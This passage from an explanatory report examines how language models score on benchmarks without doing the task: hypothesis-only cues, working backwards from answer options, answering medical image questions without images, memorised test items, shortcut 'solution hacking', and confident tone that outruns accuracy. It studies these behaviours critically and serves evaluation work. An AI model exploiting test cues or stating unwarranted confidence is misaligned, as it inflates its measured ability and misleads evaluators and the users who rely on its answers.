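Developers train language models mostly on general text rather than on one part of a benchmark, but the models can still learn cues because question writers' habits recur across many collections. There are three main ways a model can then answer a test item correctly without doing the task. The wording of the item may contain a cue, such as a word that question writers use mostly in false statements. The answer options may let the model eliminate the wrong ones or work backwards from the right one. Or the model may have seen the item and its answer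 during training.

### Removing what the task requires

A *withheld-input test* can expose some of these unearned marks. The evaluator removes the part of each item that the task requires, such as the question, the passage or the image, then has a system answer what is left and compares its score with chance. If nobody could do the task without the missing part, a score clearly above chance must come from something else. Pfungst did much the same when he lowered his head without asking a question and Hans started to tap.

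With four equally common answers, chance is 25 per cent, but if one answer is right more often than the others, a system can beat that by always giving it. The scoring rule matters too. One measure in *SciReview*, a benchmark of scientific passages with inserted errors, is recall, the share of errors a model finds. A model could find every error by marking everything as wrong. Once the researchers penalised false alarms, GPT-5.4's average recall fell from 62 to 10 per cent.

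Suppose a system scores 80 per cent on complete items and 60 per cent on items with the essential part missing, where chance is 25 per cent. A score of 60 per cent on this benchmark is then no evidence that a system can do the task, because a system can reach it without the necessary information. The missing part made the difference on at least 20 of every 100 items. The system may also have used the right information on the other 60 it answered correctly when they were complete, so we cannot conclude that it answered those from cues.

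The test can also understate the problem. A system may score no better than chance on incomplete items because the items contain no cues, or because that system failed to find them. The result limits what a benchmark score can establish, but it doesn't measure how often a given system took a shortcut.

Some evaluators run the test by training a separate, very simple classifier on the incomplete items to see whether the benchmark contains cues. Others give the incomplete items to the system they are evaluating to see whether it can answer without the missing part.

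The best-known early result of the first kind concerns *natural language inference*. Each item in this task pairs a premise (for example, that two dogs are running through a field) with a hypothesis. The system must decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true, or definitely false. The correct label depends on how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should provide no clue to it.

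In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the hypotheses, each represented as a collection of words and word pairs. It got 67.0 per cent right on SNLI, a large and widely used benchmark, where always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3 per cent. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it got 53.9 and 52.3 per cent right, compared with about 35 per cent for the most common label.

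The cues came from how people wrote the items. Crowd workers were given a premise and had to write one hypothesis that was true, one that might be true and one that was false, and they developed habits that saved time. To contradict a premise, they often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write something true, they made the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or an exact number to "at least" a smaller number. For hypotheses that might be true, they tended to add a reason or a purpose, which made those sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, because the true hypothesis in their example described two dogs as animals outdoors, and the one that might be true had some puppies running to catch a stick.

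Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. They retrained three leading models of the time on the full training data. The best scored 86.5 per cent on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4 on the easy items and 72.7 on the hard ones. The team concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues and that researchers had overestimated progress on the task.

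The gap between easy and hard items supports this, but the classifier's cues cannot explain the score of 72.7 per cent on the hard items. Those cues pointed to a wrong label on every hard item, so a system that used only them would score close to zero. The models must have got a good deal of their accuracy there from comparing the two sentences, or from cues that the classifier had missed.

Deleting the easy items would not have repaired the benchmark. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word in the other two classes and make it a cue for them. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not help much either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could label model-written items from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's items also did much better on other models'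 items than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share habits. The original cues are still in SNLI. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a classifier that saw only the hypothesis was most confident about contradictions, and it relied most on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to identify them.

### Word counts and modern benchmarks

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such cues in 19 benchmarks for language models, including tests of logic, moral judgement, spatial reasoning and law. They reduced each item to counts of its words and word pairs, or in one version to measures such as readability. This discards most of the word order, and so most of any argument. They then trained a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up.

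They reported the results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

A kappa of 0 means accuracy is no better than chance, and 1 means every answer is right. When guessing between two options gives 50 per cent accuracy, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60 per cent and a kappa of 0.6 to 80 per cent. Nine of the 19 benchmarks had a kappa above 0.2. Two of them, one on spatial inference and one on corporate lobbying, were consistently above 0.6.

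Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested whether language models use these patterns. They compared the accuracy of 44 models on items that the classifier had predicted with their accuracy on the rest. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the predictable items, but the statistical evidence was moderate, and for most other developers it was weak or absent. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive because the predictable items might be easier. In some of the legal benchmarks, the vocabulary of a passage may also be legitimate evidence for the answer and therefore not a cue.

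### Working backwards from the options

Multiple-choice questions are popular because a program can mark them, but the options add information that a person asking an ordinary question would not supply. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) measured how much 27 language models gained from this extra information on 15 benchmarks. Some were *reasoning models*, which developers have trained to write out their reasoning in a long *chain of thought* before they answer.

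The central comparison was between questions with options and the same questions without them. A model should do somewhat better with options even if it makes no clever use of them, because it can guess when it doesn't know. Let A be its accuracy without options and B its accuracy with k options. The researchers' measure of exploitation amounts to

E = B − [A + (1 − A)/k]

If a model gets 60 per cent of questions right without options, it should get 70 per cent with four options, because random guessing would get a quarter of the other 40 per cent right. If it actually gets 90 per cent, E, the difference between the actual and expected scores, is 20 points.

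Raman and colleagues report that models with more than roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and that reasoning models gained even more. This cannot hold for every large model, because OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3 per cent without options and could have gained at most 23 points. But nearly every model did better with options than guessing would explain.

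A model might also work out a slightly wrong answer and pick the option nearest to it. This explained only about 23 per cent of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Strict marking may explain some of the others, because a program marked the answers given without options by comparing numbers or formulas, and it could reject an answer that a human examiner would have accepted.

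The researchers also ran a withheld-input test, in which models were given only the options. Even the weakest reasoning model beat the strongest of the other models, and the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, scored 13 points above guessing. Results varied greatly between benchmarks. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80 per cent without the questions, where guessing would give 50 per cent at most. The options revealed more about the answers in benchmarks written as multiple-choice tests than in those that began with free answers and had options added later.

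One common remedy is to add more and harder wrong options. MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, has four options per question, while its successor MMLU-Pro has ten and leaves out questions that most models found easy. Most models could extract less from the options in MMLU-Pro than from those in MMLU, after a correction for the number of options. But the reasoning models extracted more from MMLU-Pro's options than the other models did from MMLU's, so the options had not become harder as fast as the models had improved.

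Including "no other option is correct" as an option helped more. When models saw only the options, this cut the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 to 5.3 points. But some of that drop occurred because the reasoning models chose the new option too often. They chose it 56 per cent of the time, although it was right only 25 per cent of the time, and their reasoning text suggested that they treated the exercise as a trick question.

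A more reliable approach was to have a model reason about the question before seeing the options, then answer with a single letter. Scores obtained this way were a good guide to performance without options. Reasoning models cannot answer with a single letter, because they start reasoning again once they see the options. According to the summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the wrong option a model picks often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made.

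These results show that the options help, but using them can take real reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options without the questions and examined how the models reached their answers. All scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7 per cent right on ARC, a test of school science.

The researchers classified 180 reasoning texts from three of the models. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, rejected options that were false, or guessed the missing question and answered it. Given three non-renewable energy sources and one renewable one, for example, a model might guess that the question asks for the renewable source, which requires some knowledge of science. On ARC, guessed questions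 matched the meaning of the real ones 83 per cent of the time when the model answered correctly and 9 per cent of the time when it answered wrongly.

This evidence depends on taking the models' reasoning text more or less at face value, which Balepur and colleagues do cautiously and only after some checks. They also cannot rule out that the models saw some of the questions in training, which would make the missing question much easier to guess, though none of the guesses matched the original word for word. But their argument doesn't require every such answer to be sound. If some models answer by recalling the science the item was meant to test, a score from the options alone does not prove that the item is faulty.

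A faulty item does not prove that a particular model exploited the fault. A model that knows the subject well will often answer correctly with or without the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that models were much more accurate on items they could answer from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on items the toolkit flagged as containing shortcuts than on the rest. Treating every correct answer given without the question as a shortcut would therefore have made shortcuts appear to raise scores.

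The comparison with and without options is stronger evidence on this point, because it tests the same model on the same questions. If a model is right far more often with the options in view, many of its right answers depended on them. The comparison does not show whether the model used the options cleverly or crudely, but that may not matter much for predicting how it will perform in ordinary use. Raman and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with chatbots in which only 7.2 per cent of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

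### Medical questions without the image

The same test is possible with images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question had a short description of a patient, at least one image, such as a scan or a photograph of skin, and several possible answers. The researchers asked each question with its images and again without them. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer from the text alone. The table gives the percentage of right answers with images, then without them.

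| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 / 74.9 | 80.0 / 65.0 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 / 78.4 | 75.9 / 66.5 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 / 68.9 | 66.9 / 37.3 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

The small drops on the JAMA questions are less alarming than they look, because clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged most of these questions answerable from the text. A good doctor might also recognise a disease from a full history without an image, so a model that did the same would not be taking a shortcut. But the small drops do mean that a high JAMA score is poor evidence that a model can interpret medical images.

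The 175 selected questions are a better test, because their text is often little more than a request for a diagnosis. Guessing would get 20 per cent right, or 35 questions. GPT-5 got 66 right without the images, too many to put down to luck, and 116 with them, so the images made a difference on at least 50 questions. The paper emphasises that GPT-5 could earn more than half of its score on these questions without the images, but the improvement with them also matters.

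Gu and colleagues suggest several sources for the extra marks, including the frequency of different diagnoses, associations among the options and memories of published questions. When they replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20 per cent, so the extra marks depended on the original set of options. This doesn't narrow down the source any further, because changing the options could disrupt both the memory of a question and a learnt association.

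It would be unfair to criticise the models merely for answering, because the prompts told them to reply only with one of the options, so they might as well guess. GPT-4o scored 3.4 per cent because it mostly refused to answer when the image was missing. Refusing was arguably the best response to a request for a diagnosis without the image, but under the benchmark's scoring rule it gave GPT-4o the lowest score of the five models.

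### Answers seen in training

If a benchmark's questions are public, a model's training text may include a page with a question and its answer. The test set is then no longer held out for that model, which may produce the answer from memory. Researchers call this *leakage* or *contamination*, and it can happen unintentionally.

Leakage affects benchmarks that developers take seriously. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a prominent test of software engineering. The company concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

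A remembered answer helps a model only with that question and close copies of it, while a cue helps with any question from the same source. New questions by the same writers would therefore remove the benefit of leakage but not the cues. The distinction is not sharp, though, because Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work showing that training on questions similar but not identical to those in a benchmark also raises scores.

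A withheld-input test does not reliably detect leakage. A model may reproduce a memorised answer from the options alone, and the evaluator can't tell whether memorisation or a cue produced the above-chance score. If the model reproduces the answer only when given the complete question, the test will miss the leak. Evaluators therefore need other methods, such as keeping the questions private or altering details that should change the answer.

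### Right answers by the wrong method

All the tests so far compare scores. Another approach is to read the solutions that earned the marks and check how each reached its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this for problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for what they call *solution hacking*, where the final answer is correct but an essential step uses a shortcut in place of the ability the problem is meant to test, such as guessing, searching through candidates or recalling a formula that the solver should derive.

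To apply this definition, they ask whether the shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test, whether it avoids the relevant ability or exercises it in an unusual way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that it fits some of the conditions. The same technique can therefore be acceptable in one solution and a hack in another. In one of their chemistry examples, a model had to identify a thallium salt from data that included the percentage of metal. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that this contains 81 per cent metal, and stopped. It did not rule out the carbonate and the nitrate by calculating their percentages, which are 87 and 77. In an acceptable solution to a similar problem, the model derived an equation from the data, tried iron, and then used the equation to exclude the alternatives.

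Their main mathematical example is less convincing. The problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root to estimate the size of the primes, then tested nearby numbers until a sequence gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so any six primes with the right product must be the correct answer. Whether the method counts as a shortcut depends on what the examiner wanted to test, and the question did not rule out a search.

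The language models Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 did most of the judging. They saw the problem and the solution but not the official answer, and decided by majority vote whether the solution was a hack. No model judged its own solutions, so those counted as hacks only if the other two models agreed. To check the panel, specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions without knowing the verdict of an earlier automatic judge. The panel agreed with the specialists 75.4 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the solutions they had accepted and missed 39 per cent of those they had classed as hacks.

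The share of flagged solutions rose steeply with difficulty. The table shows the percentages, first for all the models Ren and colleagues tested at each level, then for only the strongest current version from each family.

| Problems | All models | Strongest versions |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Competition problems | 28.3 | 16.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-level test | 37.4 | 26.3 |

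The second column of figures is the fairer comparison, because the results for all models include some weak models only on the two harder levels. Both columns count flagged solutions with wrong answers, which earned no marks. The share of *correct* answers that the panel flagged shows how much shortcuts inflate a score. On the two harder levels together, this share ranged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, an older model that got only a tenth of the problems right. Gemini's figure is probably too low, because Gemini was one of the judges and a flag against it needed both remaining votes.

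Ren and colleagues call all these rates lower bounds because the panel's missed hacks outnumbered its false alarms on the 300 labelled solutions, about a third of which were hacks. If the same error rates held elsewhere, the panel would overstate the rate of hacking wherever hacks made up less than about 30 per cent of solutions. A separate correction based on the earlier judge raised the estimates in all three subjects for the three strongest models in the original set, so the true rates may well be higher. But the figure for a single model could be too high or too low.

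The researchers then tested whether the models could have solved the problems properly. They told the three judging models not to use shortcuts and let them report that they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of these instructions, accuracy on the harder problems fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, and the models gave up on 22.5 per cent. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only slightly, from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. Most of the lost marks had therefore come from solutions the panel would have flagged, and the models seldom replaced these with proper derivations.

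On competition mathematics, by contrast, one milder version raised the share of correct and unflagged answers from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent. The models had therefore sometimes taken a shortcut when they could have derived the answer. These results call for some caution because the researchers developed the instructions and the judging method from the same expert labels, so a model that followed the instructions might partly have learnt to write solutions the panel would accept.

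Mistakes in a model's reasoning are different from shortcuts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a correct answer but an error somewhere in the reasoning. In eight, the error was in an exploratory passage or the model had corrected it. In seven, it concerned a side issue, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. Ren and colleagues found higher rates, but the results don't conflict, because a model can reach the answer by searching through candidates without making a false step. When they used an ordinary step-by-step error checker to look for hacks, it flagged 53 per cent of the acceptable solutions and missed about 15 per cent of the hacks.

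## Where the confident tone comes from and why people trust it

A benchmark score summarises hundreds of marked answers, but a person using a chatbot usually has one answer and nothing to check it against, so they tend to judge it partly by how sure it sounds. Hans's spectators did much the same when they took his energetic last stamp as a sign of certainty.

### Probability, statement and tone

The word "confidence" can refer to three different things in a language model, and they don't always match. *Model confidence* is the probability that the model computes for its answer. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, scale them so they add up to one, and take the largest. Users rarely see this number, and companies often don't release it.

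*Stated confidence* is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90 per cent". *Tone* is the impression that the wording gives. "He was born on 30 September" sounds more certain than "I think he was born in the autumn", though neither sentence states a probability. A model may give its best option a probability of only 0.4 and then write a paragraph supporting it that expresses no doubt.

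A language model generates its statements of confidence the same way it generates the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model has learnt how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it. This is a good reason to check a model's stated confidence against its results, but it does not prove that the stated confidence is uninformative. Generated text can still carry information about whether an answer is right, and for some models it evidently does.

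### Calibration

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should be right, and the same should hold at every other level. To measure this, researchers usually sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10 per cent, 10 to 20 per cent and so on, and compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

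ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the average confidence in the bin and acc_b is the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 answers with 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 points in the first bin and equals it in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

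ECE changes with the choice of bins and does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence scores help people decide which answers to believe. A system that is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence has an ECE of zero, but its right and wrong answers get the same score. To measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, researchers use the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

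The two-signal example shows how a cue affects both measures. In training, the cue was right in 95 per cent of cases and the system's reading of the feature was right in 85 per cent. When the signals agree, the ideal learner outputs a confidence of 99 per cent. When they conflict, it follows the cue and outputs a confidence of 77 per cent.

| Signals | Confidence reported | Right while the cue holds | Right once the cue is random |
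|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| Conflict | 77% | 77% | 15% |

The learner is perfectly calibrated while the cue remains as reliable as it was in training. Once the cue matches the label only half the time, the signals conflict in half the cases, and the learner averages 88 per cent confidence and 50 per cent accuracy, raising its ECE from 0 to 0.38. The learner can't detect the change from any individual case, so it keeps reporting the confidence that the cue used to justify. When the signals agree, it still reports 99 per cent confidence, although their agreement now justifies only 85 per cent. The extra 14 points reflect how strong the cue was in training.

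The AUC, however, stays at 0.85 throughout. The learner is right whenever the cue is right, and the two signals then agree only if the system has also read the feature correctly, which it does 85 per cent of the time whatever happens to the cue. So 85 per cent of right answers carry the higher confidence, as do 15 per cent of wrong ones, both before and after the change. The confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, and somebody who checked only that would see no problem. But it no longer matches how often the answers are right. An answer given with 77 per cent confidence is now much more likely to be wrong than right.

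### What training and scoring reward

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models produce plausible falsehoods, usually called *hallucinations*. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn.

Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A model can learn to spell words correctly in sentences it has never seen because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so the model has little basis for predicting one that appears in its training text once or never. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text.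 If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage.

This stage tends to produce good calibration, at least on text like the training text. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to a kind of continuation that is right 60 per cent of the time. Its average penalty on a two-way choice is −0.6 ln 0.8 − 0.4 ln 0.2, or about 0.78 nats. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the penalty to 0.67, so training pushes the probability down. The paper's formal version of this argument covers only a weak kind of calibration, measured at a single threshold. But OpenAI published measurements in 2023 showing that its model GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage and less so after reinforcement learning.

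A calibrated model could still say "I don't know" when every answer has a low probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom do so because of how developers test them. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of ten widely used benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

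OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, shows how much such scoring can hide. The table gives two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. But when gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, although a model told of the penalty in advance might have abstained more often.

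Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a penalty in the question. The evaluator chooses a threshold t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being correct then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50 per cent the penalty is 1 point, and with 90 per cent it is 9. (For 75 per cent the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The researchers want this rule in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

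The mathematics here is hard to dispute, but it describes an incentive and doesn't measure how much of any model's behaviour that incentive caused. Scoring a finished model doesn't change it, but the scores matter because developers use them to choose between versions, or train models on similar rewards.

Right-or-wrong scoring is also a better explanation for the guessing than for the confident tone. "Probably 30 September" and "30 September" earn the same point if the date is right, so the scoring does not reward dropping "probably". The tone more likely comes from ratings, since developers also train models on people's choices between answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if these ratings favour length and confidence over accuracy, training will shift a model towards detailed fabrication. This follows if raters do have that preference, but the argument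 does not establish how strongly they favour a confident tone.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Recent measurements vary widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them give each answer with a percentage for their confidence. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts the researchers considered unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

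They scored the results with the *Brier score*, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always says 25 per cent gets 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting a confidence to match, even though several of them had reasonable accuracy. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 0.367. Nearly all its answers came with a confidence of either around 25 per cent or 80 to 100 per cent.

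The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a calibrated model that is nearly always right gets a better (lower) score than a calibrated model that is often unsure. The score therefore cannot show whether the paper is right that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The two best scores are also the same to three decimal places. A score above 0.1875 does not prove poor calibration either, because a calibrated model that always states 70 per cent confidence, and is right 70 per cent of the time, scores 0.21. But a perfectly calibrated model never scores above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 shows that its stated confidence was badly off.

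On the unknowable questions, the stronger models gave their confidence as 25 per cent, as if they were guessing, but they were right far more often than one time in four. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe this as underconfidence. If nobody could know the answers, though, the wording or the options must have given something away, as they did in many of the withheld-input tests. Whatever it was did not help the human volunteer, who was working in a hurry and got 28 per cent of these questions right.

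Stated confidence is also of little use for comparing the accuracy of different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models an easy quiz on reading values from pictures of charts. The table shows each model's percentage of right answers and its average stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
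| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 97.8 |

A user who went by stated confidence would have trusted Gemini over Fable, even though Fable made far fewer mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the quiz, but that may just be because the quiz was easy enough for a confidence of 98 to be about right. On a harder task, combining facts from invented financial documents, its stated confidence was still about 98, but its accuracy was 83 per cent.

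The samples are small, with 102 answers per model on the quiz and 41 questions, each asked three times, on the documents. The program that marked the document task accepted any response containing the expected answer, and Sánchez's own audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on this rule. The gap between 98 and 83 is large enough to take seriously, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

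### How users judge an answer

Users usually see neither the model's probabilities nor a stated percentage, so they have to rely on the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recorded a model's confidence in its answer to a question, had the model write an explanation of that answer, and showed people the question and explanation. The participants then estimated the probability that the model was right. The study tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o on trivia questions.

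The models' own probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right than people's judgments were. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and questions | Model confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached people reading the explanations. People's estimates also had a much higher calibration error than the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

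The study's design may partly explain this overestimate. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of its selected questions right, and PaLM 2 got 50 per cent. Participants who had a fair idea of how these models did on typical questions would have seemed overconfident on this set. This objection does not apply to the AUC, which depends on telling right answers from wrong ones and not on guessing the overall success rate.

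In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. People's trust was highest for "I am sure" and lowest for "I am not sure", whichever model had written the text. Participants read the words sensibly, as they would with another person, but in this experiment the words had no connection to how confident the model actually was, as reflected in its probabilities.

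Length had a similar effect. People trusted answers more with a long explanation (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than with a short one (34 words), and more with a short one than with none. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference. In this report's terms, participants treated length as evidence of correctness when it was only a cue. If the people who rate answers during training react the same way, training on their ratings will make answers longer and more assured whether or not they become more accurate.

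Wording can help people judge a model's answers if it matches the model's confidence. The researchers selected the judgements in which it did, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing judgements, not a test of a working system, but it suggests that much of the problem lies in how models express themselves.

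Matching the wording to the model's confidence made participants' trust better informed, but it did not make their answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and in 82 per cent of cases they chose the same option. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 per cent of the time. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, so even when they rightly suspected a mistake, they had no better answer to give. Experts who saw the same wording might have corrected more of the mistakes.

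### From one answer to the next

People also use a good answer to one question to decide whether to trust a model with another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks.

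For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, they often followed a pattern that would make sense if they were judging a human being. A wrong answer to an easy question made them doubt the model on hard questions, but a right answer made little difference. Llama-2 70B, one of the larger models of the time, repeatedly broke this pattern. It correctly calculated an economic quantity, which led people to expect more of it in arithmetic, and then got a basic sum wrong. It kept track of the positions of footballers in one problem but failed in another that was worded almost identically.

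The paper uses a thought experiment to show how such expectations can make a better model worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first fail at calculus uses it only for arithmetic and gets right answers every time. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus trusts it with all three subjects. If the questions are split evenly among the subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong.

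Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models. They weighted the harm of wrongly trusting a model against the benefit of rightly trusting it, and scored how well people's expectations would fit each model's actual results. GPT-4 scored highest with equal weights, at 0.569, but lowest with weights for a user who needs to be 99 per cent sure before relying on a model, at 0.379. The highest score in that second setting was only 0.392, so the reversal is slight. The expectations also came from a program trained to imitate survey responses, not from people who had used the eight models. The result is weak evidence that more capable models mislead people more, and it isn't direct evidence about models from 2026.

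The inference that went wrong is sound for people because of how they acquire skills. Someone who can do multivariable calculus has almost certainly learnt single-variable calculus, because the harder subject uses the easier one and courses teach the easier one first. Someone who explains an economic concept well has probably spent years around numbers. But a language model learns from all its training text together, and may have seen a thousand worked examples of a difficult problem and few of an easy one.

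*Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on this unevenness, argues that a bar exam is a reasonable guide to how a person will practise law partly because we can assume the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet. That assumption may not hold for a language model, so its score may not predict the same thing as a person's score.

Recent models are still uneven on some tasks. On Sánchez's chart quiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 92.6 per cent of the two-step questions right but only 67.6 per cent of the one-step questions, on which the other five models made no mistakes. A person who could do the two-step questions would have had no trouble with the one-step questions. But on the document task, all six models in the study behaved much as people might expect. When they had only the relevant documents, they correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups, and between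 55 and 86 per cent of those that needed five. Ordinary ideas of difficulty may or may not apply to a model, and a user can only find out by testing it on the task in question.

### When the questioner supplies the answer

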